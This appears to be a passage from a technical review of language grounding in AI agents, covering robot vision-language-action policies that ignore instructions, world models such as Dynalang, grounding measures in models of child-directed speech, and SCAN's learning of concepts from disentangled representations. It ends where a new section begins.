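Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use information theory to explain why a VLA might learn to ignore instructions. Let v be the view, ℓ the instruction and a the robot's action. The quantity I(a; ℓ | v) measures, in bits, how much the action reveals about the instruction to someone who already knows the view. It equals the uncertainty about the instruction given the view, minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is also known:

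I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The inequality holds because the remaining entropy, H(ℓ | v, a), can't be negative. H(ℓ | v) depends only on which instructions the designers paired with which scenes, so data collection fixes this limit before training starts.

The same quantity measures what a policy loses by ignoring language. Mutual information is symmetric, so

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ).

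A policy trained to imitate demonstrations can reach an average log loss no lower than H(a | v) from the view v alone, and no lower than H(a | v, ℓ) when it also has the words ℓ. The difference is the most that language can reduce the lowest achievable loss, and it can't exceed H(ℓ | v).

Suppose that in one kitchen scene the instruction is "open the drawer" 95% of the time and "put the bowl on the stove" 5% of the time. Then

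H(ℓ | v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

If a scene has two possible instructions and "open the drawer" is given 95% of the time, a policy that ignores the words and always opens the drawer succeeds 95% of the time. If the two instructions are equally common, the entropy of the instruction given the scene is 1 bit, and the same policy succeeds half the time. If the scene always comes with the same instruction, the entropy is zero. Hermann and colleagues drew objects and instructions at random, but people who record robot demonstrations often repeat one task many times in a fixed scene.

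Frame by frame, the words can matter even less than these figures suggest, because the view includes the robot's arm. Once the arm is halfway to the drawer, its position leaves little doubt about the instruction. In a recording of several hundred frames, the policy may need the words only in the first few.

When H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, the bound limits how much the training data can reward the use of words. But a pretrained model may already be sensitive to words before this training, and the training may never remove that sensitivity, so whether it survives has to be tested. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the model can't learn any dependence on language beyond what the view already contains.

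### Policies that do well without the instruction

Lian and colleagues tested how well a robot model performs without language by training one copy of a vision-language-action (VLA) model with instructions and another with images only. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the copy with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the copy without them 44.6%.

They repeated this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of its four parts, each scene has only one task. The copy without instructions scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% on these parts, and the copy with instructions scored 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0%. In the fourth part, LIBERO Goal, several tasks share the same scene, and the copy without instructions scored 9.8% while the copy with them scored 97.4%. LIBERO Goal has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would get by guessing the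 task.

In a third test, Lian and colleagues trained on varied recordings of real robots. The copy without instructions predicted actions with an error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the copy with instructions, and then failed almost completely in a simulator that looked different. They take this as evidence of the shortcut. But an ordinary model trained on the same recordings succeeded 55.2% of the time in that simulator, so it must have got something useful from the instructions.

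These experiments show that the benchmarks seldom require language, but a model trained with instructions might still use them even where it could succeed without them. Researchers have to change either the instruction or the scene given to a trained model to find out whether it ignores the instruction.

### What happens when the instruction or the scene changes

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six VLAs. In one test, they moved objects in LIBERO scenes, for example by swapping the requested object with another. In another, they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. The table shows how often each model completed its task. The figures for the original tasks come from the models' developers, except for π0.5, which Zhang and colleagues tested themselves.

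| Model | Original tasks | Objects moved | Different instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 11.2% | 27.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |

A robot can fail a task for many reasons, so Zhang and colleagues also recorded where the gripper first closed in five of the tasks. When the requested object had swapped places with another, five of the six models almost always closed the gripper on the object now in its old place. π0.5 usually did too, but it went to the right object in 42 of 200 episodes.

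When the instruction changed but the scene did not, the models split into two groups. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the object that the scene's usual task called for, as one would expect from the bound on H(ℓ | v). π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 responded to the new words with a memorised movement, going to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes even though it was now somewhere else.

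This memorised movement has a similar explanation. If x is the position of the requested object, then

I(a; x | ℓ) ≤ H(x | ℓ).

When the milk is in the same place in every demonstration of "pick up the milk", H(x | ℓ) is zero, and a policy does no worse by going to that place without checking that the milk is there. To prevent this, designers have to vary the position of each object as well as the instructions within a scene.

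π0.5 did worse when the change was larger. In a separate test, it went to the right object every time when the object had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of the time at 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of the time beyond that. On the milder layout changes in a benchmark called LIBERO-Plus, it completed 85.8% of its tasks. But on LIBERO-CF, where Fang and colleagues paired familiar scenes with different instructions that a robot could carry out there, it completed only 12.3%.

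### A model that finds the object and reaches elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models that followed a memorised movement could still find the named object in the image. They measured which parts of the image received attention from the object's name inside the network. This attention did not follow an object to its new position in π0 and π0-FAST, but it did in π0.5. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of the word's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. All three models descend from the same vision-language model, which could find named objects before it had any robot training. π0 and π0-FAST lost this ability during their general robot training, before they were trained on LIBERO.

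To test whether this information affects behaviour, Zhang and colleagues blocked, one at a time, the two routes by which words can reach π0.5's actions. The image representation can take in the instruction and pass the result to the part of the network that produces actions, or that part can read the instruction directly. In 200 episodes with moved objects, the unmodified model went to the right object 29 times, by a stricter count than before. It never did so when the route through the image was blocked, but did so 64 times when the direct route was blocked.

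π0.5 has therefore grounded the names of at least some of these objects in the causal sense, since the word helps the network find the object and this helps to steer the arm. But the same word also steers the arm towards the object's old place by the direct route, which usually wins. In the original scenes, the model still went to the right object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place there, so success in training could not reveal the conflict.

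So two robots can make the same mistake for different reasons. One may be unable to find the milk, while the other finds it but still reaches for the old place. A success rate doesn't show which problem a robot has, and the two problems may need different fixes.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, so that the model can't infer the instruction from the view alone. LIBERO Goal does this, and there the model with instructions scored 97.4%, while the model without them could only guess the task. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more ambiguous scenes, but they note that much data already exists and would be expensive to record again.

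Counterfactual labels let designers reuse old recordings. If a recording shows a robot opening a drawer, the designers add another instruction that makes sense in the same view, such as putting the bowl on the stove, and an action that fits it. The new action is needed because changing only the instruction would teach the robot to open the drawer when someone asks for the bowl. If each view originally had one instruction and now appears equally often with two, H(ℓ | v), the entropy of the instruction given the view, rises from zero to 1 bit. Glossop and colleagues report in *CAST* (2026) that counterfactual labels improve how well vision-language-action models (VLAs) follow instructions.

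### Separating habit from instruction

Other methods change the policy instead of the data. By Bayes' rule, any policy that follows instructions can be written as

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v).

The first factor, p(a | v), describes what robots usually do in such a scene. The fraction measures how much more probable the instruction becomes once the action is known. When a scene always has the same instruction, the fraction is 1, so the action depends only on the scene.

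The BayesVLA method learns the two parts separately. It first trains p(a | v) on a large collection of images and actions, then freezes it and trains the part that depends on the instruction. The first stage, a form of action pretraining, needs no language, so the robot can learn much about movement from unlabelled recordings.

LangForce, Lian and colleagues' method, trains both parts at once, with an extra term meant to increase the fraction. It raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in the simulator where the model without instructions had failed. LangForce also needs a change to the network, but that change accounted for only about two points of the gain. On the 24 household tasks, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. In tests with a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, successes rose from 71 to 97 in 120 attempts. When asked to pick up a block of a colour missing from training, the arm succeeded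 in 9 of 30 attempts, up from 2, though π0.5 succeeded in 7 without this method.

The gains are real, but the derivation may not explain them. As the paper describes it, the extra term requires the network to predict the instruction from the image and from internal codes that it computes from the image alone. These codes can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't in the image, so in practice the term seems to train the network to predict the instruction from the image, much like the language-prediction objective that Hermann and colleagues used in 2017. It may help by preserving the model's language ability. That would fit the paper's finding that the ordinary VLA produced gibberish when given a mathematics problem, while the LangForce model could still solve it.

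### Correcting a finished model

Zhang and colleagues corrected π0.5 without retraining it. The model produces a movement by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps. At each step the network predicts a direction of change, u. The researchers also compute the direction with each route blocked. The difference that the image route makes is u_g, and the difference that the direct route makes is u_d. Their method, called PSG, then uses

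u + 5u_g − u_d,

which strengthens the influence of the object's position in the image and removes the direct influence of the words. An earlier method, CAG, compares the model's predictions with and without the whole instruction and amplifies the difference. This strengthens both routes together, including the one that leads to the old place. The table compares them with two methods that require training, RSS and APT.

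| Method | Original tasks | Objects moved | Different instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 unchanged | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| π0.5 with CAG | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 46.1% | 37.1% |
| APT | 96.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% |

The effect of PSG varied by object. When the milk had moved, the unmodified model never went to it in 50 episodes; with PSG, it did so in 46. PSG didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name hardly affected where the network looked. CAG made some cases worse. With the alphabet soup, it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 in 50, and most of the errors were reaches for the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

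PSG can only amplify a connection that the model already has. Zhang and colleagues also chose its settings partly using starting positions that reappeared in the evaluation, and they tested it only in simulation. Even the best methods in the table leave more than half of the altered tasks unfinished.

### Whether reinforcement learning would help

The robot models in these experiments all learned by imitating demonstrations. RL would correct either shortcut only if it lost reward during training, for example by making the robot reach for the wrong object. When every training scene has one instruction and every object stays in its usual place, both shortcuts earn full reward, so RL wouldn't correct them.

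With a rare instruction, RL can even provide a weaker correction than imitation does. Take the kitchen scene with the 95/5 split, and a policy that has learned to ignore the words and copy the mixture of demonstrations. When someone asks it to put the bowl on the stove, it tries to do so with probability ε = 0.05. Let z be the log-odds of that choice. A demonstration of the right action pushes z upwards in proportion to

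d(log ε)/dz = 1 − ε = 0.95.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average push from RL is

dε/dz = ε(1 − ε) ≈ 0.048,

or one-twentieth as much, because the policy seldom tries the right action and so seldom finds out that it pays. Meanwhile, the common instruction keeps rewarding it for opening the drawer. If the two instructions are equally common and ε is 0.5, the push from RL is half as strong as the push from imitation, which is much less of a handicap.

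RL is more likely to help because of the practice it allows. In a simulator, designers can easily pair each scene with many instructions and move the objects between episodes. The SIMA Team did something similar for SIMA 2 when it put people in random game situations and asked them to suggest several tasks for each. The same view then came with different instructions, so a policy that ignored them would often have failed. But SIMA 2 learned from demonstrations before RL, and the team reports the effects of the two stages separately only for tests of coding, mathematics and science. We therefore can't tell from SIMA 2's success rates how much RL improved its use of instructions.

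Carta and colleagues compared RL with imitation directly, though in a text-only world. On the task of going to a named object, Flan-T5 succeeded 82% of the time after RL and 73% after imitating the same number of steps by a program that never failed. With invented object names, the figures were 74% and 63%. This is modest evidence for RL, from a small model and a single task. The comparison also doesn't test either shortcut, because the agent read a new description of its surroundings at every step and the objects had no usual places to memorise.

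## Learning words by predicting what comes next

An agent that learns from rewards or demonstrations has a reason to use a word only if the word changes what it should do. But for many sentences, the right action depends on the agent's task. Suppose someone tells a household robot "I put the bowls away". If the robot is tidying up, it should move on to the next job, but if it is serving dinner, it should get the bowls. Lin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, use this example to argue that the best action can be a poor guide to what a sentence means. What the robot will see is a better guide, because it will find the bowls when it opens the cabinet, whatever its task.

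A network that predicts its own observations can learn from this. Suppose the bowls are in the cabinet half the time. If the network ignores the sentence, its best prediction gives seeing them there a probability of ½, for a loss of −ln ½ ≈ 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A network that has connected "bowls" and "away" with the contents of the cabinet can bring the loss close to zero. The next image shows whether the prediction was right, so nobody has to reward the robot for obeying.

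DeepMind's 2017 agent was also trained to predict the next image, but only from the current image and its own action. Lin and colleagues' agent, Dynalang, predicts from words as well.

### How Dynalang learns

Dynalang's world model extends DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to act by imagining what its actions will lead to. At each time step t, the model takes in one image xₜ and one token lₜ, which is a word or a piece of one. The sentence "the bottle is in the living room" therefore takes at least seven steps to arrive, and the agent keeps moving and seeing other things in the meantime. The model has three parts:

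zₜ ~ enc(xₜ, lₜ, hₜ),

ẑₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁ = seq(zₜ, hₜ, aₜ),

x̂ₜ, l̂ₜ, r̂ₜ, ĉₜ = dec(zₜ, hₜ).

The encoder compresses the image and the token into a code zₜ, using a running memory hₜ. The sequence model, a recurrent network, combines the code and the memory with the agent's action aₜ to predict the next code before the next image and token arrive. The decoder reconstructs the image and the token from the code, and predicts the reward (r) and whether the episode continues (c).

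Training reduces the decoder's errors and also the gap between predicted and actual codes,

L_pred = 0.5 × max(1, KL[zₜ ‖ ẑₜ]),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions over codes differ. Because of the maximum, a difference of less than one nat creates no further pressure. Another term, with a weight of 0.1, makes the codes themselves easier to predict. Since the decoder has to recover the image from the code, a model that predicts the next code is in effect predicting the next image, and the same goes for words and rewards. An agent that has read where the bottle is will make smaller errors in the living room if its memory has kept the sentence in a form that helps it to predict a bottle.

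The policy trains only on imagined experience. From each stored moment, the policy chooses actions while the world model predicts the resulting codes and rewards for 15 steps, and actor-critic updates then increase the imagined reward. Instructions need no special treatment because they help the world model make predictions, as other sentences do. For example, "Get the bottle" helps it predict a reward for picking up the bottle.

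### Hints that no one rewards the agent for using

Lin and colleagues built a grid-world home, HomeGrid, to test whether an agent can use language other than instructions. The agent sees only the nine squares around it. It has 100 steps to complete as many tasks as it can, such as getting the plates, and earns a reward of 1 for each. It may also receive hints about where things are or which action opens a particular bin, or the correction "no, turn around" when it is moving away from its goal. The agent earns no reward for following a hint and could learn the same things by exploring.

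Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with task sentences alone. Lin and colleagues compared it with two model-free agents, IMPALA and R2D2, which learn a policy directly from rewards without a world model. IMPALA hardly learned the tasks. R2D2 learned to use the task sentences and the corrections, which are closely related to reward, but its score fell as it received more varied language.

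Each of these results comes from only two training runs. Dynalang was also much larger, with 281 million parameters compared with 27 million for R2D2 and 10 million for IMPALA, although enlarging both to more than 30 million didn't improve their performance in another game, Messenger. Another comparison on Messenger better isolates the role of language in prediction. Lin and colleagues kept DreamerV3's world model but gave the words only to the policy, so the world model predicted images without using the words. This agent did much worse than Dynalang on the easiest stage.

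The world model's predictions of future observations give some evidence of what it had learned. Given a sentence saying that the papers and the bottle were in the living room, it sometimes predicted the papers on the table there and sometimes the bottle. It predicted a reward for picking up the object on the table only when that object was the papers, which the task called for. These are selected examples, so they show that the model can connect the sentence to the room but not how reliably it does so.

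Dynalang also followed written directions through photorealistic scans of real homes more successfully than R2D2, though less successfully than systems that learn from expert demonstrations or are designed specifically for navigation.

Dynalang has explicit language supervision, but it doesn't need a reward for each kind of sentence it learns to use. The program that writes the hints looks up where the bottle is, so a hint describes what the agent will see later. The agent also earns rewards for carrying out tasks, and part of its loss is the error in reconstructing words. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes Dynalang as learning to ground language without explicit supervision for grounding, which is true in the sense that nobody labels the bottle when the agent sees it.

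### Learning from text with no world attached

Because the world model trains separately from the policy, it can also learn from text alone. Lin and colleagues first trained the model on text, with images and actions set to zero. They then trained the whole agent on the second stage of Messenger, where it has to read a manual to find out which character is the enemy.

An agent that learned its words from scratch in the game struggled at this stage. Pretraining on the game's manuals brought its performance much closer to that of an agent with word vectors from T5, a pretrained language model. Pretraining on two million short stories written by GPT-4, about 500 million tokens, made it perform better than the T5 agent.

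The stories had no images, so the model can't have learned from them what any character looks like. But it could learn which words people use in similar ways, which would help in the game much as BERT's pretraining helped with "mug" and "cup". Lin and colleagues suggest that the model also learns from the stories how sentences unfold, so it doesn't have to learn this while playing.

### Manuals for games the agent has not played

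Lin and colleagues measured how well Dynalang learned the Messenger games it trained on. Dynalang made progress at the third and hardest stage, but EMMA, which was designed for Messenger, did not. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang from its published code and tested it on new games. The table shows the share of new games that each agent won.

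| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |
| EMMA | 85% | 45% | 10% |
| CRL | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 52% | 35% |

CRL is a model-free agent with a safeguard against assuming that a character always has the same role. EMMA's figures come from training without practice on easier stages, although such practice helps it a great deal at stage 2.

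Dynalang could evidently learn to play well with a manual without learning to read a new one. Nguyen and Lee suspect this is because nothing in its network matches sentences to individual characters. Their agent, LED-WM, is also based on DreamerV3 but uses attention to match each symbol on the screen to a sentence, much as EMMA does. It also uses the symbol's direction of movement, measured by the cosine of the angle between the symbol's last move and the line from the agent to the symbol. The cosine is 1 when a character moves directly away from the agent and −1 when it moves directly towards the agent, so LED-WM can match "the ferry chasing you" to a symbol by behaviour as well as by name.

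LED-WM predicts rewards, the end of the game and its own next code. It has no decoder, so it doesn't reconstruct images or words. Like EMMA, it therefore learns which sentence describes which symbol without explicit language supervision, although it relies on a pretrained network, here T5, to encode the sentences.

LED-WM's result at stage 2 was weak because in every training game at that stage, one character chased the agent, one fled and one stood still. It won 97% of new games that kept this pattern but only 52% of those that changed it. LED-WM also gained little from practising in games it simulated after reading a new manual. At stage 3, this practice raised its average score from −0.11 to −0.01, a difference within the variation between training runs.

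### Recent models that combine language and prediction

Most newer systems get their knowledge of words from pretrained models and use prediction to plan or to improve control. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) describes LAGO, which connects the sentence to the world model's own codes instead of using a separate vision-language model to estimate how close the agent is to its goal. In the paper's tests, agents using one such vision-language model, PE-Core, succeeded in only 6% of attempts on one set of tasks and none on another. LAGO also did better than a model given extra training on demonstrations from each environment.

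*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) introduces Somniloquy, a system that learns to describe in words what its world model imagines. A sentence can then serve as a goal, because the policy can earn an imagined reward of 1 as soon as the description of its imagined path contains that sentence. After the agent took 50,000 random steps without rewards in a BabyAI room, Barker and Leonetti trained four policies in imagination, each to go to a different object. All four reached their objects every time in the real room. The room's layout never changed, so this doesn't show that the policies would work elsewhere. A program wrote the descriptions Somniloquy learned from, so the method replaces a reward that depends on the instruction with paired captions.

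In *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to predict the next subtask in words, a future image and the robot's movements. Leaving out the image prediction lowered success from 92.9% to 91.0% on a set of tasks that use two robot arms, while leaving out the subtask prediction lowered it from 56.5% to 17.3% on four tasks that require memory. But the model uses its predicted subtasks as a record of what it has already done, so the second drop may be mostly due to lost memory. The model also started from a pretrained vision-language model, and the researchers supplied the subtask sentences.

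A system that learns about the world mainly from other data may need little language. *World Models* reports that a robot system called LUMOS learned to follow instructions inside a world model, with language annotations for less than 1% of its data.

*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction to choose between plans. Its agent proposes 128 movements from the instruction alone, then predicts the results of the eight most promising and picks one. Many robot models ignore the instruction, but this agent can't do so in the first step because it has no other input. Others start from a pretrained video model and train it to predict the robot's actions together with the video, as in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). *JEPA-WAM* (2026) notes that tests of such models have focused more on whether the robot completes its task than on whether it follows the instruction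 when several tasks involve similar behaviour.

### Measuring how much a scene helps to predict a word

None of these results shows where in a network a word becomes connected to the thing it names. Wu and colleagues looked for this connection directly in their models of parents' and children's speech. These models use one token for "book" in a scene note and another for "book" in speech. They started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge of words.

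The test used 100 nouns that young children commonly learn, with ten short contexts for each, none of which the models saw in training. In one context, a note about the scene mentions that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave "book" as the next spoken word. They then replaced "book" in the note with each of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy", and recorded the probability of "book" again.

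The grounding information gain of a noun v is the average difference in surprisal between the two conditions:

G(v) = average of [ln P(v spoken | v in scene) − ln P(v spoken | u in scene)],

where the average covers all ten contexts and all 99 replacement nouns u. If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 when the scene contains a book and 0.05 when it contains a toy, the gain is

ln 0.20 − ln 0.05 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

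A positive gain doesn't necessarily mean the model has become better at naming the book. Suppose the model would give "book" a probability of 0.10 if the scene mentioned no object. Then half of the 1.39 nats comes from the book raising that probability, and the other half from the toy lowering it. Both effects require the model to connect scene tokens with spoken words, but only the first measures how well it names what is there.

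The gain grew throughout training in Transformers and in Mamba-2, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues then checked whether the models had just memorised which tokens often appear together. For each noun, they counted the stretches of 512 training tokens that contained both its scene token and its spoken token, and tested how well the logarithm of this count predicted the noun's gain. The relationship strengthened early in training and then weakened, even though the gain kept growing.

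Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the result. Their finding rules out the simplest explanation, that the gain follows the co-occurrence count. But a model that learned only associations might produce the same pattern if it learned the frequent pairs first and the rarer ones later, because once it had learned both, the count would no longer predict the gain. A stricter test would compare nouns with equal counts but different associations. For example, the scene token might reliably come just before the spoken word for some nouns, but only appear in the same passage for others.

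### The attention heads that carry the connection

In a 12-layer Transformer, the scene token influenced the prediction most in layers 7 to 9. The model's intermediate predictions of the next word also started to improve markedly at layer 7. Wu and colleagues classified an attention head as an aggregate head if at least 30% of its influence ran from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. They measured this influence by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight.

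Switching off these heads did more harm as training progressed. The table shows surprisal in nats for the text experiment and for a second experiment that used images instead of the scene notes.

| Scene | Training steps | Unmodified | Aggregate heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| Text | 10,000 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| Text | 20,000 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |
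| Image | 20,000 | 9.21 | 9.96 | 9.95 |
| Image | 100,000 | 8.24 | 9.42 | 8.84 |
| Image | 300,000 | 7.69 | 8.96 | 8.11 |

After 20,000 steps with text, switching off about seven heads raised surprisal by 0.85, which cuts the typical probability of the correct word from about 0.85% to 0.36%. We should expect some effect because the researchers chose these heads by their influence on the same loss. But they chose the gather heads in a similar way, and switching those off did no harm.

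One-directional LSTMs showed almost no gain, and how often two tokens occurred together explained more and more of the small gain they did show. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way an LSTM compresses everything it has read, so that it cannot look up the scene token later. Compression can't be the whole explanation, since Mamba-2 also compresses its past into a memory of fixed size. Dynalang's sequence model, a close relative of the LSTM, also learned to use hints about objects the agent saw only later. The failure therefore seems to apply to LSTMs trained in this way, not to recurrent networks in general.

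### When the scene is an image

The scene tokens in the text experiment are themselves words, so the model may have learned to match two vocabularies, as a bilingual dictionary does, without connecting either to perception. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of how models bind symbols to one another.

They addressed the objection with a dataset of photographs paired with questions and answers about them. DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without any text, turned each photograph into vectors that went directly into the language model. CLIP, the more common choice, learned from captions, so its image vectors already contain information about language. For the mismatched condition, an image generator repainted the part of the photograph that showed the object, and the model then had to answer a question such as "what is it?"

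The gain appeared again, though it was smaller, and the effect of co-occurrence again rose early and fell later. The aggregate heads now carried information from the object's part of the image. After 300,000 steps, switching them off raised surprisal by 1.27, compared with 0.42 for switching off the same number of random heads. At 20,000 steps, the two had practically the same effect, so the aggregate heads became especially important during training.

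The image experiment therefore answers the objection about words, but the model remained poor at naming objects. Although the image made the correct word more likely, the model still typically gave it a probability of only about 0.05% (a surprisal of 7.69).

### What the training data still provide

The loss used to train Wu and colleagues' models did not explicitly require them to connect speech with scenes, so next-word prediction is not a grounding objective. It is still a language objective, because its targets include words that people chose.

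The data also have to pair words with scenes in time. Let w be the next word, s the scene and c the earlier speech. The most that the scene can reduce the average surprisal of the next word is

I(w; s | c) = H(w | c) − H(w | c, s).

If parents talked without regard to their surroundings, this would be zero, and seeing the scene would not help a model predict their speech. The learner would then have to match words to things using only the overall structure of each.

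A close link between words and scenes helps this kind of training, but it also lets a robot that learns from demonstrations ignore its instructions. If people in one kitchen always talk about the drawer, a model that predicts words from scenes can learn to expect "drawer" there. To learn which part of the kitchen is the drawer, it also needs examples of drawers in other scenes.

Wu and colleagues' models also don't act. They go from a scene to a word, whereas an agent told to fetch a book must go from the word to the book and then work out how to reach it. Doing the first well doesn't guarantee doing the second well. The XWORLD network, for example, answered questions well but followed few commands.

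## Learning concepts first and attaching words afterwards

Agents that start from random weights have to learn what the world contains and what words mean at the same time. For DeepMind's 2017 agent, learning the words was probably the smaller task, which suggests learning concepts before words. An agent could form concepts from experience without language, which is easy to collect, and then learn each word from a few examples.

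Suppose a learner already tracks an object's colour, shape and size separately. Someone shows it a red ball, a small red mug and a large red hat, and says "red" each time. Colour is the only property they share, so three examples are enough to settle what "red" refers to. A learner that can only compare pixels would first have to discover that colour is a property. The proposal therefore depends on whether experience without language produces concepts that match the ones people have words for.

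### Separating the properties of a picture

In *SCAN* (2017), Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues trained a system in two stages on pictures of a simulated room. The wall, the floor and the single object each had one of 16 colours, and the object was a hat, a suitcase or an ice lolly. The first stage used only the pictures and was meant to produce a disentangled representation, in which separate units track separate properties of the scene.

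The network for this stage is a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture x into a mean and a spread for each of 32 units. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the picture from values z drawn from those distributions. Training raises

L_x = E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the rebuilt picture is more accurate. In the second, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a default in which every unit independently has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them acts as a charge for using units. A unit that stays at the default costs nothing. A unit with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 costs

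½(1² + 0.1² − 1 − ln 0.1²) ≈ 2.3 nats,

and β multiplies the charge. An ordinary variational autoencoder has a β of 1, while Higgins and colleagues used 53 for the room. At that price the network has to use its units sparingly, and it often ends up giving each independent property its own units, although nothing in the formula mentions properties. In the room, it used two units for each colour, one for hue and one for brightness.

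The system departed from this formula only in how it measured accuracy. It compared features from another network instead of raw pixels, because a high β can otherwise make the β-VAE drop details that take up little of the picture.

### How SCAN works out what a symbol refers to

In the second stage, a new network, SCAN, receives a symbol y and outputs a mean and a spread for each of the same 32 units. A symbol is a list of attributes, such as "white suitcase, blue wall", written as a row of zeros with a 1 for each attribute. Training raises

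L_y = E[log p(y | z_y)] − β KL(q(z_y | y) ‖ p(z_y)) − λ KL(q(z_x | x) ‖ q(z_y | y)).

The first two terms make an autoencoder for symbols. The third pulls the symbol's distribution, q(z_y | y), towards the distributions that the β-VAE gives for matching pictures, q(z_x | x). The appendix gives λ as 10 and β as 1 for this stage. The main text swaps these values, but it also explains that the third term needs the greater weight.

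The third term is a forward divergence, which means that the pictures' distribution comes first. To see why this matters, consider one unit, and suppose that each picture gives it some mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we ignore the other two terms, the best distribution for the symbol is centred on the average of those means, and its variance is

σ² = 0.1² + the variance of the means.

If three pictures come with the word "red" and the unit for object colour has a mean of 1 in all three, that unit's σ is 0.1. If the unit for the background has means of −1, 0 and 1, their variance is 2/3 and σ is about 0.82, not far from the default of 1. So "red" fixes the colour and leaves the background almost free. When SCAN generates pictures of "red", the background varies because it is not part of the word's meaning.

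If the two distributions were swapped, the best σ would be 0.1 for both units, and "red" would mean a red object in front of one particular background.

Higgins and colleagues observed this process as SCAN learned "cyan wall" from 15 pictures, shown in three increasingly varied groups of five. The number of units that the phrase fixed fell from six to four to two, and the remaining two represented the wall's hue and brightness.

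### How well SCAN learned

SCAN learned 133 of the 18,883 possible concepts from ten pictures each. It then generated pictures for 50 new symbols, and a separate classifier checked whether the pictures showed the right attributes. Because some colours look alike, a colour counted as correct if it was among the classifier's top three predictions. Pictures with random attributes would score roughly 0.2. In the last column, a lower score is better because it means the unspecified details varied more.

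| System | Accuracy, taught symbols | Accuracy, new symbols | Lack of variety, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, disentangled vision (β = 53) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| SCAN, entangled vision (β = 20) | 0.65 | 0.42 | 3.98 |
| SCAN, entangled vision (β = 1) | 0.58 | 0.36 | 1.22 |
| SCAN, entangled vision (β = 0.1) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| SCAN with the divergence reversed | 0.86 | 0.81 | 9.20 |
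| JMVAE | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2.87 |
| TrELBO | 0.81 | 0.69 | 6.86 |

JMVAE and TrELBO are earlier models that learn one shared code for pictures and symbols. SCAN outperformed them by much less than it outperformed its own entangled versions. The reversed version was slightly more accurate than SCAN but produced nearly the same picture each time, as we would expect from the "red" example.

The new symbols here are new combinations of familiar attributes. SCAN had already been trained on "white", "suitcase" and "blue wall" as parts of other symbols, so the test measures compositional generalisation. Ten pictures per concept also means more than ten per attribute, because each attribute is part of several concepts. If the 133 concepts were a uniform sample, each of the 16 wall colours was part of about eight of them and so appeared in about 80 labelled pictures. This is still very few compared with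 the number of examples used by the agents that learned from rewards.

SCAN could also learn words that combine concepts. It learned three operators, AND, IGNORE and IN COMMON, from ten instructions each, with 20 pictures per instruction. For example, "blueberry" and "bluebell" have blue IN COMMON. Using these operators to reach the 50 new concepts, SCAN again scored 0.79, while JMVAE scored 0.61 and TrELBO 0.37.

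Tests on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, showed the limits of the approach. SCAN learned many of the attributes, but it could not learn "sideburns" because the β-VAE had never found a factor for them. More labelled examples would not have helped, since the second stage can only select among the factors that the first stage found. Other attributes failed for simpler reasons; the researchers had cropped out the neckties, for example, so SCAN could not learn "wearing necktie". SCAN also reproduced the labellers' biases, applying "attractive" mostly to young white women.

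### An agent that practises before it learns any words

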